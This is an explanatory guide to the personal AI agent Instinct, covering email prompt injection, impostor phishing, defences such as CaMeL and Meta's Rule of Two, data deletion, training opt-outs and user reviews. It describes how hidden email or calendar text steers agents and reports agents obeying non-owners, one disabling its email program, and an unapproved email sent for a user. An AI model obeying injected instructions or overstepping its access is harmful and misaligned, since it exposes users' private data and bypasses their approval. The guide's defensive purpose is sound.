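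The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the visitor's text. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text. An agent also cannot ignore every request in an email. In the invented case of Ana's missing airline points, the airline's staff asked for a boarding pass, and the agent was right to send one.

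The user may never see the hostile text, because a sender can put it in white letters on a white background, in an attachment or in the description of a calendar event. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi et al., 2025) showed that a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to operate the lights and boiler in a connected home. Google has since added defences.

A hostile message can also take effect weeks after it arrives, when an agent retrieves it while searching stored mail. If the software has saved a false claim from the message in its notes about the user, deleting the email won't remove the note.

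### Private data, outside text and a way to send

In *Prompt injection*, a series on his programming blog, Willison (2025) warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to find private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

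An Instinct agent linked to a user's Gmail can normally read private mail, receives outside text in every email, and can send information by email, web form or phone. Opening a web page can also send data, because the page's address can contain it, so refusing permission to send email blocks only one way for data to leave.

Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, says in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes personal agents productive can also endanger their users.

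In October 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two*. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. If a job needs all three, a person should supervise it. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that some pairs of properties are still dangerous. An agent without access to private data could follow a stranger's instruction to delete files or place an order.

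Most of Instinct's more useful jobs need all three. To chase a refund, the agent has to read the shop's emails, find the receipt and write back. Under Meta's rule, that work would need supervision, such as approval before the agent sends each message.

### When the agent is wrong about who is writing

An agent that never mistakes an email for an order from its user could still fall for ordinary phishing. Someone might pose as the user's boss or accountant and ask for a document, and the agent would send it because it believes the request comes from someone allowed to have it.

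TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* describes a test by the security company Varonis. Varonis used OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, to set up an agent called Pinchy, and connected it to a browser and a Gmail inbox filled with fake internal material. Pinchy blocked malicious links and apps, but even with strict settings it granted access to sensitive material when a request seemed urgent. Varonis concluded that software should force an agent to verify identities before acting.

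Email offers only part of that verification. Mail providers can check whether a message came from the domain in its address, which exposes crude forgeries. They can't tell whether "Priya" at an unfamiliar address is the Priya the user knows, and a message from her hijacked account will pass these checks. For an unusual request, the agent would have to ask its user or contact Priya some other way.

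Agents can also misjudge who has authority over them even when nobody hides their identity. *Agents of Chaos* presents eleven case studies from a laboratory where researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and other tools. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners and gave them access they shouldn't have had. In another case, an agent trying to keep something confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program.

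### Alex Cohen's test

Alex Cohen, co-founder of the startup Hello Patient, tested Instinct in the summer of 2026 and found he could easily influence it by email, then deleted his account. He reportedly used a fresh Gmail account for the test. If he sent the message from that account, Instinct took direction from a stranger. If Instinct was reading that account's mail, it had no earlier correspondence to help it judge the sender.

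Captain Compliance calls Cohen's result prompt injection, while SC Media says only that users found the agent easy to phish. Neither describes the email or the agent's response, or says how many attempts it took. Separating emails from instructions more reliably would help against prompt injection but not against a convincing impostor, so the remedy depends on which attack it was.

The test is still a warning, because Cohen was an ordinary early user with no reported inside access. But it involved an early version of the agent and doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed. Instinct's operator later said it had made changes to prevent some actions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026). That entry concerns the email sent in Katie Jacobs Stanton's name and doesn't specify the actions, so it is unclear whether Cohen's approach would still work. Nobody appears to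 have reported a criminal using the approach against an Instinct user.

### Instinct's two barriers

According to the 虎嗅网 editors' summary of Shinn's September interview, Instinct has two safety systems that are independent of the main model: the gatekeeper, which checks actions before they take effect, and a firewall, which screens what comes in from outside. The summary says the systems are meant to stop prompt injections and hallucinations, which are details the model has made up.

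Instinct has not published how its firewall or gatekeeper works. The firewall might be a smaller model trained to recognise hostile text, and the gatekeeper might combine fixed rules with a second model that compares each action with the user's request. The table shows what such systems could be expected to do.

| Problem | Screening of outside text | Check on the action |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden command on a web page | Probably catches familiar wording but may miss new wording | Could stop an email or purchase that doesn't fit the user's request |
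| An impostor's polite request for a file | Probably misses it, because it resembles normal mail | Could ask the user before a file goes to a new address |
| A fake invoice with the fraudster's bank details | May miss it, because real invoices look the same | May miss it if the user asked the agent to pay that bill |
| A detail the agent made up | Can't catch it, because no outsider wrote it | Could catch it by comparing the action with its source |

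Two barriers can be much better than one. Suppose the firewall stops 99% of hostile emails and an attacker sends 100 different ones. The chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. If the gatekeeper independently stops 95% of the harmful actions that follow, the chance that at least one attack succeeds drops to about 5%.

Those figures are only illustrative, and they assume the two systems fail independently. If both rely on similar language models, wording that fools one may fool the other. A gatekeeper is more robust if it never reads the stranger's email and checks only the action, the recipient and the user's own request. But it then has less information about the reason for the action, so it will probably interrupt the user more often.

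There appears to be no published outside test or audit of either barrier. Google's security assessment for stored Gmail data doesn't test the agent's decisions.

### How well defences work in research

Screening has a poor record against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its own rules. Several of the defences filtered incoming text. The developers of most of the 12 had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had largely tested against fixed sets of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a contest with about 500 human participants. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the human contestants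 got past all of them.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that limits what hostile text can change rather than trying to recognise it.

Suppose a user asks, "Send Priya the address in Marcus's last email." One model receives only that request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends it to Priya. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can only return the address. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before sending anything. A command in Marcus's email can't add a recipient or a new step, because the first model wrote the program without reading the email.

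The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, calendars, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also processed nearly three times as much text in a typical task, which would be a serious problem for a free service that is short of computing power.

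CaMeL can't verify the address in the email, so a fraudster could still supply a false one. It also works less well for open-ended jobs, such as cancelling a subscription on an unfamiliar website, than for jobs the agent can plan in advance. If the user says "Do whatever Marcus needs", the agent can't make a plan until it has read what Marcus wrote. Instinct has not said whether it uses a comparable design.

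A more recent test suggests that models themselves have become harder to fool. Willison (2026) reports on a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to extract secrets from an OpenClaw assistant by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against revealing credentials, running commands from emails or sending data to outside addresses.

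The result would suggest a success rate below about 0.05% per email if all the attempts had been equally good, but skilled attackers are better than the average contestant. The assistant also had an easier job than Instinct's agent, because it could refuse anything that resembled a request for secrets, whereas an agent claiming a refund has to send some personal information to strangers. Instinct probably also gives routine mail to cheaper models, which may be easier to fool than Opus 4.6.

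### Warning signs and ways to limit the damage

The clearest warning sign is an action that doesn't follow from anything the user asked for. The agent might propose emailing someone the user has never heard of, or ask for a password during a job that shouldn't need one. A digest that tells the user to call a number urgently is also suspect, since the words may come from the sender rather than the agent's assessment. The user should open the original email and look up the number elsewhere.

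Other signs appear outside the chat:

- one-time codes or password-reset emails that neither the user nor a current job explains
- unfamiliar messages in Gmail's Sent folder or bin
- a new forwarding rule in Gmail's settings
- replies from strangers to emails the user doesn't remember approving

Asking the agent whether someone has tricked it is a weak test, because the hostile text may still be influencing its answers. Gmail's folders are better evidence, although they won't show messages sent from the agent's separate address. If something looks wrong, the user should disconnect the account before investigating.

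Criminals can also phish users by imitating the agent's normal setup. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) warns of criminals who send people links to a genuine permission screen for a malicious app. Anyone who approves gives the criminals an access token, which keeps working even if the victim changes the password. Instinct sends its Google link by text, so a fake one could look natural. Asking for the link in the existing Instinct conversation is safer than following one that arrives unprompted. It also helps to check the app's name and permissions before agreeing, though the FBI notes that criminals name their apps after legitimate kinds of service, so a plausible name isn't proof that an app is safe.

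The most effective safeguard is to remove one part of Willison's trifecta. If a user leaves Gmail and Drive unlinked and forwards single emails to the agent, a hostile email could still mislead the agent, but it could expose only the forwarded emails and whatever else Instinct already holds. Keeping passwords for banks and other important accounts out of the vault also helps. The least-access table in the section on connecting accounts lists the minimum access needed for each common job.

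The wording of a request can also limit the risk. A user who writes "Tell me what the sender wants" keeps the decision, whereas "Deal with this email" invites the agent to do whatever the sender asks. For bills, the user can tell the agent to pay only into accounts it has paid before and to ask about any change of bank details. The user should confirm the change by calling a number from an older bill, because a fraudster may have put their own number on the new one.

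## Disconnecting, deleting data and opting out of training

Disconnecting Gmail stops Instinct from reading new mail, but it doesn't remove the mail Instinct has already copied. Once the user revokes the access token, Google refuses Instinct's requests, but Instinct's software can still search the copies stored on its own systems. Deleting an email in Gmail may not remove Instinct's copy either, because that depends on whether the software checks for deletions.

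Other companies that import users' data work the same way. The AI company Imbue tells users of its product Mind that revoking access stops further collection from Google, but it keeps the data it already has until the user deletes it. The developer platform Entire has a similar rule for content it imports from other services. Stored email is unusually private, though, and an agent may keep using it.

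### Claire Vo's inbox summary

Claire Vo, the early user who found full emails in her exported data, disconnected Instinct from her Google account in August 2026. Hours later, the agent sent her another summary of her inbox. When she asked why, the agent replied that it kept the emails in plain text for later searches, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026).

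Her digest was most likely still running on stored mail. The timer that starts the digest doesn't depend on the Google connection, and the software could still find her old messages. According to the OECD's AI-generated entry, Instinct accessed inboxes after users had revoked its access, but Vo's report doesn't establish that. Evidence for it would be a summary containing an email that arrived after she disconnected, and nobody seems to have reported one.

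The export supports the agent's explanation, which would be weak evidence by itself because the model may not have information about how the company stores data. But "plain text" could mean either that Instinct doesn't encrypt the emails, so anyone who stole the database could read them, or only that the agent receives them as readable words, which is possible even if the company encrypts its disks.

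### Peter Yang's deletion request

The product designer Peter Yang asked Instinct to delete his Gmail records, and it refused. Captain Compliance and The AI Downside both report that the team added a control for deleting external data to the settings after public complaints. The control existed by August 27. An agent can delete stored mail only if its developers have given it a tool to do so, so the refusal may have reflected a missing feature more than a decision to keep his mail. For the same reason, a chat reply such as "All deleted" would be poor evidence that the mail was gone.

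Instinct's privacy policy of August 26 lets users request deletion of their Google data at any time, and it presents deleting the whole account as a further option. The passage doesn't explain how to make the request, but the settings control provides a way. Bhatia, relying on other users' reports, wrote in October that people have to request deletion through the dashboard.

A user can most likely delete stored Gmail data in December 2026 and keep the account. How much the deletion control removes is less certain, since nobody appears to have published a test of it. It may delete the emails but leave old digests in the chat, or notes that the software drew from the emails, such as the date a warranty ends. It may also leave emails that the user forwarded, if Instinct treats those as messages to the agent and not as external data.

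### The licence over user data

Screenshots of Instinct's terms of service spread on X in August 2026. Under the terms shown, users grant the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, reproduce, publish, distribute and modify their materials, and to use them to train models.

A licence is permission to use something that still belongs to someone else. Almost every online service needs one, because it can't display a photo or summarise an email without copying it. Many services end the licence when the user deletes the material. A perpetual licence has no end date, and an irrevocable one continues even if the user withdraws consent. Instinct's licence permits the company to keep the data but doesn't require it to, so the company can offer deletion without breaking its own terms.

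Captain Compliance argues that this licence wording is hard to reconcile with deletion rights under US state privacy laws if the company treats stored mail as training material it may keep. Where those laws apply, they should override the licence. California's privacy law, for example, voids contract terms that waive a consumer's rights under it. The licence matters more for people who aren't protected by such a law.

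Instinct revised its privacy policy on August 26, two days after TechCrunch reported the testers' concerns, and told the *Wall Street Journal* it was taking the concerns seriously. It doesn't appear to have explained what it changed. The revised policy contains narrower commitments than the licence, including the training opt-out and the separate rules for Google data. It isn't clear which document would prevail in a dispute, though a court might well give weight to the more specific promise.

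The August 26 policy appears to be the latest. The public descriptions of the terms also date from that summer, and Instinct may have changed the licence since. A user can check by looking at the revision date on each document and searching the terms for "perpetual". Instinct promises in the policy to make reasonable efforts to notify users, for example by email, of material changes to how it uses their information.

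### What Instinct may train on

Instinct trains AI models on users' information unless they opt out. Most major chatbots do the same with consumer conversations, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). Conversations with an agent can be more revealing, though, because people send it their travel plans, medical appointments and draft replies to their employer.

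Users can opt out on the settings page. Instinct's policy puts four limits on that choice:

- It applies only from then on. Instinct may keep using models that it trained on the user's information earlier.
- It doesn't cover information flagged for safety review. Instinct may still train on that to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance its safety research.
- It covers only model training. The company can still use the information to improve its services in other ways, such as by studying which requests fail.
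- It may make the agent less able to handle the user's particular needs.

The first limit leaves it unclear whether opting out covers older data. If someone joins in September, opts out in December, and Instinct trains a new model in January, the company might exclude all of that person's messages from the January training, or only those sent after the opt-out. The policy's phrase "go-forward basis" could mean either, so the cautious choice is to opt out on the first day.

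The second limit is also vague, because Instinct doesn't explain in the policy what causes a flag. If software flags messages automatically, it could catch an innocent one, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. A user who has opted out may not know that their message was flagged.

Instinct states that it does not use information from Google Workspace's programming interfaces to "evaluate, fine-tune, train, or improve AI models", whether or not the user has opted out. The policy includes no exception for safety reviews. Outside AI providers may process the data to help run the service, but Instinct doesn't disclose it to them for training. Google's rules for developers also forbid using such data to train general-purpose models, so Instinct could lose its access to Gmail if it broke this promise.

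### The same email by another route

The Google rule depends on how an email reaches Instinct, not on what it contains. Instinct is not allowed to train on a hospital letter that arrives through the Gmail link. If the user forwards the same letter to the agent, Instinct receives it as an ordinary message. It then seems to fall under the general rule, which has training on by default.

The table applies the wording of the August 26 policy to each route. Instinct has not confirmed these readings.

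| How the email reaches Instinct | Can Instinct train on it by default? | And after an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the Gmail link | No | No |
| The user forwards it to the agent | Probably | Only if flagged for safety review |
| The user pastes it into a text or sends a screenshot | Yes | Only if flagged for safety review |
| The Mac app captures it on the screen | Probably | Only if flagged for safety review |
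| The agent signs in to Gmail in its browser with a password | Unclear, since the data doesn't come through Google's programming interface | Probably only if flagged for safety review |
| The agent quotes it in a digest, using the Gmail link | Probably not, because Google's rules also cover data derived from the original | Probably not |

The same email can fall under two rules. If a user with a linked Gmail account forwards an email to the agent, Instinct may get one copy through Google and another as incoming mail, and only the Google copy has the stronger protection. A chat can also mix Google data with the user's own messages. A digest drawn from Google data might mention a biopsy result, and the user might text back, "Move my Thursday meeting, I need to see the doctor about the biopsy." That reply counts as the user's own message, even though it repeats a detail from the digest.

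Users who follow the advice to forward single emails instead of linking a mailbox should opt out of training first, because the Google rule won't protect forwarded emails.

### How to withdraw, step by step

Connecting Google takes one tap, but leaving Instinct takes longer because the user has to end each kind of access in a different place. Before leaving, the user should tell the agent to stop its scheduled jobs and should save the details of any bookings it has made. If the agent opened accounts with its own email address, the user should change the contact address on them while that mailbox still works. The user should also export the data that Instinct holds, as Vo did, so that it can be compared with a later export to see what has been removed.

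1. Revoke access at Google. In the Google account settings, the user opens the list of third-party connections, selects Instinct and removes its access. Instinct also lets users disconnect through its settings or by asking the agent, but Google's page works without any cooperation from Instinct. To check, the user makes sure Instinct has left the list, then sends themselves an email containing an invented word, such as "plumbaroo". An hour later, they ask the agent what the plumbaroo email was about. It shouldn't know, unless it can still open Gmail with a password.

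2. Delete the stored data in Instinct. The user looks in the settings for the control that deletes external data. Afterwards they ask about an old email that the agent could find before, such as the boiler warranty, and request a new export. The export is the better check, because an agent can fail to find an email that is still there. If old messages remain after a few days, the user should write to the company and keep a copy of the request.

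3. Opt out of model training. After changing the setting, the user reloads the page to make sure the choice has been saved and takes a dated screenshot. No outsider can check which data went into a model, so the screenshot proves the choice but not that the company followed it. Anyone who plans to leave slowly can take this step first, since every day before it adds messages that Instinct may train on.

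4. Change every password the agent has had. This includes passwords typed into the chat as well as those in the vault. Captain Compliance quotes the investor Michael Mignano's warning that people will increasingly give passwords to outside apps, unaware of how those apps store them. The user should also sign out all other devices, including the browser on Instinct's cloud computer. Most large sites list the active sessions, and the user's own devices should be the only ones left. If the agent had the Google password, this is the time to repeat the plumbaroo test with a new word.

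5. Remove the payment card. The user deletes it from Instinct and from any shop where the agent saved it, and tells the bank that Instinct may no longer use it. A replacement card is safer if the agent typed the number into many websites. Even that may not stop a subscription, because card networks often pass the new number to merchants with regular charges, so the user should cancel subscriptions separately. The check is to read the next two statements.

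6. Delete the account. This comes last because the user needs the settings page for the earlier steps. Under Instinct's policy, deleting the account also deletes the information it previously collected from Google Workspace. The user should save any confirmation and then try to sign in again, which should fail. A reply to a text is a less reliable sign, since the service may answer any number that writes to it.

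Deleting an Instinct account also doesn't clear the iMessage or WhatsApp thread on the user's phone, or its backups. Old digests and anything typed into the chat stay there until the user removes them.

### Deletion rights in California and the EU

California residents have a legal right to ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. The business must respond within 45 days, which it can extend once by another 45. It must also tell its service providers to delete the information. It can keep what it needs for certain purposes, such as security, completing a transaction or meeting a legal duty.

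It's less clear whether this law covers Instinct yet. It applies to companies that do business in California and had revenue above about $26.6 million in the previous calendar year. For a request made in 2026, that year is 2025, when Instinct was a new company with few customers, if any. The law also covers companies that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians or households, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing it. Having 100,000 users isn't enough unless the company buys, sells or shares their data, and Instinct says it doesn't sell their information.

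The position could change in January 2027. At September's spending rate of $1 billion a year, an average commission of 3% would bring in $30 million a year, above the threshold. But most of the growth came late in 2026, so the actual commission for that year could be much lower.

In the meantime, users can also point to the promise in Instinct's policy that they can have their Google data deleted. US consumer-protection law forbids companies from misleading customers about their data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a privacy promise, even if no state law required the company to make it.

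The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of a company's revenue. It gives people the right to have their data erased in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company normally has a month to answer and can take two more for complex requests. If it refuses, the person can complain to a national data protection authority for free.

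The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services, including free ones, to people there or monitor their behaviour. A website doesn't count as an offer merely because Europeans can open it. Muñoz's apparent use of Instinct from Spain would support a claim that the GDPR applies to Instinct, but might not be enough to prove it.

Data is harder to delete once a model has been trained on it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and one person's email usually isn't stored in any single place among them, so the surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without it. It is legally unsettled how far deletion rights extend to trained models. California amended its law in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. The same year, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't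 automatically anonymous, and that a regulator may in some cases order a company to erase such a model. Instinct's policy allows it to keep using models it trained before a user opted out, which could conflict with such an order.

A written request works best if it lists the data to delete, for example: "Please delete all personal information you hold about me, including copies of my email, messages I forwarded, saved notes and screen captures. Please confirm when this is done, and tell me what you are keeping and why." Users can also ask how long deleted data stays in backups.

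### The people who wrote the emails

When someone links Gmail, Instinct can copy messages from other people, such as a sister's account of her divorce or a colleague's complaint about their manager. The senders didn't agree to this and probably don't know about it. They can't opt out, because the user controls the settings.

The Google rule partly protects them because it bars training on anything that comes through the Gmail link, whoever wrote it. But if the user forwards the sister's email or pastes it into the chat, her words fall under the user's training setting, which the user may never have thought about.

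California law gives her little help because its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and Instinct got her email from someone else's mailbox. She could have a stronger claim to find out what the company holds about her, if the law applies to Instinct at all.

The sister's position is stronger under the GDPR, which protects anyone whose data a company handles, customer or not. The law exempts people who use data for purely personal purposes, so the user is normally free to read and organise family mail with an assistant. The exemption doesn't cover the company providing the assistant. Without the sister's consent, Instinct would need another legal ground, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires weighing its reasons for using the data against her rights. Entire relies on this ground for other people's information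 in the content it imports. Health details need a further justification, which is harder to find for a friend's email about an illness.

The GDPR also generally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Instinct could argue that writing to everyone whose messages appear in its users' mailboxes would be disproportionate, and might create a new privacy problem by revealing who uses the service. A correspondent who finds out some other way can still object or ask for erasure. Instinct would then have to find that person's messages among the copies from many users' mailboxes, and a name or an email address may not be enough to find them all.

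Captain Compliance expects employees to connect personal agents to work accounts whether or not company policy allows it, and warns that the stored copies could cause problems when a lawsuit requires the company to produce its documents. Lawyers and therapists also have a professional duty of confidentiality, which still applies when an assistant handles their clients' email. People in such jobs should keep work accounts unlinked unless their employer has approved the connection.

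Users can keep sensitive emails away from the agent by leaving Gmail unlinked and forwarding only the messages they want it to handle, such as those from a plumber. Gmail's reading permissions cover the whole mailbox, so if a user links Gmail and tells the agent to ignore a friend's emails, it may not mention them, but the software could still copy them.

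## What people found after weeks of use

Most published accounts of Instinct come from people who had used it for a few days or weeks. The longest detailed one appears to be Bhatia's review for the technology site Android Authority, published on October 17, 2026, after about a month of use. The review covers one writer, who texted the agent through WhatsApp and had linked his Gmail account.

### One reviewer's month

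Bhatia had avoided AI agents for a long time, partly because he was getting tired of having so much AI in his life. But with his wedding coming up, he had more errands than usual to hand over.

He asked Instinct to watch flight prices, claim missing airline points and contact customer support for him. The agent also helped him collect insurance quotes, shortlist hotels and Airbnbs for his bachelor trip, and create an interactive wedding invitation that opens in a browser. None of the vendors he had contacted could make one within his budget. He doesn't say how the first three jobs turned out, but the other three produced something he could use.

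He called Instinct "extremely good, with some big caveats". He valued it most for jobs he would otherwise have kept putting off, and he was surprised by how well it handled most of the complicated ones, though he doesn't say which it handled less well. His caveats were mainly about privacy. He had given the agent access to his inbox, and he disliked that Instinct keeps stored emails after a user disconnects Gmail. The reply it sent without his approval also worried him.

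Bhatia did not count the tasks, the errors or the minutes saved, so his personal review can't provide a success rate. This matters most for the unapproved email, which would be 5% of the agent's replies that month if it sent 20, but 0.5% if it sent 200. He also didn't give the same jobs to another agent or time himself doing them. Time saved would be an awkward measure for some of the jobs anyway, since he might never have done them without the agent.

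### Other users' results

Muñoz was more sceptical at first. When Instinct listed its abilities during setup, he thought Claude or ChatGPT could already do all of it, and he closed the chat. A week later he had completed three jobs with it and was "seriously impressed" (translated from Spanish). Besides the air-conditioning quotes and the music supplies, he had it complain about a pair of running shoes that were falling apart after nine months. He sent two photos of the damage and asked it to find the receipt in his email and work out how to contact the manufacturer. It filed the complaint within minutes, and the company offered him a voucher for the price of the shoes.

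He estimates that buying the music supplies himself would have taken a couple of hours. The accounts give few other time figures. He also had a better experience with approvals than Bhatia did. Instinct showed him the email to the air-conditioning firms and waited while he checked and edited it. These two experiences, one good and one bad, are too few to show how reliably the agent asks for approval.

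Fintech Brain Food's writer had the agent move the pub lunch twice, and both changes worked. Instinct also booked cycling lessons for the writer's daughter and made better sense of the coming week than ChatGPT did with access to the same calendar. The newsletter also lists what Instinct did for Sheel Mohnot, an early user, in five days. It found a podiatrist covered by his insurance and filled in the forms, booked an appointment at the motor vehicle office, linked two United Airlines reservations, and negotiated a Comcast bill down from $100 to $60, which would save $480 a year if the bill is monthly and the new price lasts. The newsletter is very favourable overall, but it says that Instinct "still breaks" and sometimes hands the job back to the user.

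After a few weeks of use, Creator Economy's writer was also positive about Instinct, at least for ordinary errands. Instinct emailed a golf instructor to arrange a lesson and scheduled a reminder to call a sushi restaurant that takes bookings only by phone. The newsletter was offering paying subscribers access to Instinct as a perk, so it had a reason to review the agent favorably.

The same newsletter writer repeated an email test by Alex Cohen, the founder who deleted his Instinct account. Cohen had emailed his main inbox from a new Gmail account, asking Instinct to summarise all his open tasks, and it did. When the writer tried this, Instinct no longer seemed to follow the emailed request. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one known attack.

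Shorter endorsements add little detail. Neely says he has tried many assistants and Instinct is the first to become part of his day. His post includes an invitation link and says he has no connection with the company. *The Sydney Morning Herald* covered the app on September 20, and BriefTea's summary contrasts the app's practical abilities with other AI that is "better at writing fiction".

In October, *Business Insider* reported on four early adopters who had restricted or deleted Instinct or Meta's Muse. One case involved a two-factor prompt from a phone carrier. Carrier accounts need particular care because someone who gets into one can take over the phone number and receive the codes that banks and other sites send by text. These four cases can show what puts people off, but they can't be used to estimate how many users leave.

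Direct Message News says the cancelled flight, the $200 restaurant fee and the Resy suspension are "not edge cases". Neither these three failures nor Mohnot's four successes can establish how reliable the agent is. People tend to post about results that delight or anger them, and rarely about an ordinary reminder that arrived on time.

Opinion was still divided in late November and early December. On November 25, Al Bayan ran the headline *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (2026), or "Instinct: smart personal assistant or Trojan horse?" In *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*, published in the Israeli business newspaper *Globes* on December 2, וייזברג (2026) calls the company an intriguing competitor to Meta that also carries risk.

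### What the growth and retention figures can show

Instinct's own figures cover far more people than the reviews do. Nexithon Technologies reports that Instinct passed 100,000 users within weeks of launching. It is unclear whether that includes everyone who signed up or only those who still use the agent.

Shinn reported daily growth of about 10%, up from about 1% at the start. The company had spent nothing on marketing. According to 龙, Shinn also said that about 10% of users give away one of their five invitations each day. That suggests people like the product enough to recommend it, but scarce invitations are also attractive in themselves. The company decides how many invitations to issue, so the growth rate partly reflects how many people it chooses to let in.

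Growth at that pace can't last long either, because 10% a day from 100,000 users in late September would mean 100 million users by about December 10. The company does not appear to have published a newer count.

The retention figure is the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. Shinn said 80% of users stay after connecting a sensitive account or card, but didn't say over what period. In Huxiu's summary, the figure also covers only users who have benefited from the agent, which by itself raises it.

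Even without that condition, the people who connect accounts differ from those who don't. The table shows an invented group of 1,000 new users in which connecting an account has no effect on whether anyone stays. Half are keen users, 90% of whom stay, and half are casual users, 20% of whom stay. The keen users are also more willing to connect an account.

| | Connect an account | Of these, stay | Don't connect | Of these, stay |
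|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 keen users | 350 | 315 | 150 | 135 |
| 500 casual users | 50 | 10 | 450 | 90 |
| All 1,000 | 400 | 325 (81%) | 600 | 225 (38%) |

Retention is 81% among users who link their mailboxes and 38% among those who don't. Linking didn't change anyone's behaviour, so persuading casual users to do it would not make them stay.

Timing exaggerates the difference further, because people who quit on the third day have rarely connected a core account by then. A fairer comparison would include only people still active after three weeks.

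Some users may also stay because switching is a nuisance. MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse*, a review in an investment newsletter, says that after connecting every account and sharing passwords with one agent, its writer would be very reluctant to repeat the process with another. If other users feel the same, high retention would partly reflect the effort of switching.

Many people must still find the agent useful if four in five of those with a linked mailbox really do keep using it for months. The share of users who link a card, 40%, is a more reliable figure because, according to 龙, Shinn said it includes people who had already left. If the 80% retention figure covered only these card users, they would account for 32 long-term users out of every 100 people who joined. People who linked only a mailbox would add to that, as would any who stayed without linking anything, but the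 company has given no figures for either group.

### Instinct and Muse on the same jobs

Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026. MBI Deep Dives gave Muse and Instinct the same two requests. Its comparison is based on about a day with Muse and some earlier use of Instinct.

The first task was to find an Airbnb near Mendocino, California, for eight adults from December 26 to 31. Instinct took about an hour to respond. Muse searched the site much as a person would and returned a long block of text with several options. It then started the booking and asked for permission to pay, which the writer refused because this was only a test. Muse said it couldn't have finished anyway without the writer's Airbnb login.

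The second was a Chipotle meal through the delivery service DoorDash. Instinct took eight minutes to respond. Muse suggested meals but got stuck signing in. Google kept asking the writer to confirm the login, even after the writer had done so, and the writer gave up after three rounds. The writer had had similar problems with Instinct.

Muse was quicker in this test, but it completed neither order. Instinct was short of computing power that month, so its times may have improved since.

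Muse made errors in shopping too. It quoted an expired discount on a winter jacket, and it found a deodorant on Amazon with a later delivery date than the writer could get in Amazon's app. The writer concluded that existing apps were still better for hotels, food delivery and shopping.

Both agents get better reviews for watching an inbox or a website. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) had Muse go through his Gmail, and it found an important message he had missed. He also had it scan eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. The first list was poor, but after he specified the condition and type of listing he wanted, the scans replaced about 30 minutes of searching a night. These jobs resemble the morning digest and flight-price alerts that Bhatia gave Instinct, though neither reviewer tested both agents.

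The two services differ more clearly in how people get access and what the companies promise.

| | Instinct | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where people use it | Texts, calls, email and WhatsApp | Its own app, at first only in the US, and WhatsApp |
| Joining and price | Invitation needed and free, as of September | Free up to 100 million tokens (units of text) a week, then $20 or $100 a month |
| Gmail | Can link several accounts | Can link several accounts |
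| Approvals | Asked Muñoz before emailing, but not Bhatia | Meta says sensitive actions need approval; it asked MBI Deep Dives before paying |
| Data use | Trains on user information unless the user opts out, but not on data from the Google link | Meta says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems |

Meta's statements on approvals and advertising come from Sacra's profile of Instinct. It is unclear from the advertising promise whether Meta trains models on the conversations, so the promise can't be compared directly with Instinct's training rules. It is hard to predict how long the free allowance will last. MBI Deep Dives used 81% of a week's tokens almost immediately, while Radochia used about 6% a day.

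Instinct's approval step is stronger for purchases than it was for email in Bhatia's experience. Fintech Brain Food reports that US users can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link shows the user the merchant and the amount, and the user approves the purchase in Link's app. Link then gives Instinct a single-use card for that amount, so the agent never sees the user's own card number. Software outside the agent enforces this limit, which isn't true of a rule given in the chat. The limit doesn't cover emails or cancellations, and the agent may still be able to pay without Link if the user has also given it an ordinary card.

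Both agents depend on websites allowing them access. *here come the bots* (Judd, 2026) reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, so the deodorant test might not get as far today. United Airlines said in November that it was moving to block bots from booking, ticketing and check-in, which could affect jobs like the one Instinct did for Mohnot. Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A good review from September is therefore weak evidence that an agent can still do the same job on the same site.

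### A two-week trial

Users can collect the numbers that the reviews lack by keeping a log for two weeks. Before the first day, they can list about 20 jobs they expect to come up and write down how many minutes each would take by hand. Estimates made afterwards are less reliable, because a user who enjoyed watching the agent work may exaggerate the effort it saved. Users can also mark the jobs they would probably never do without the agent.

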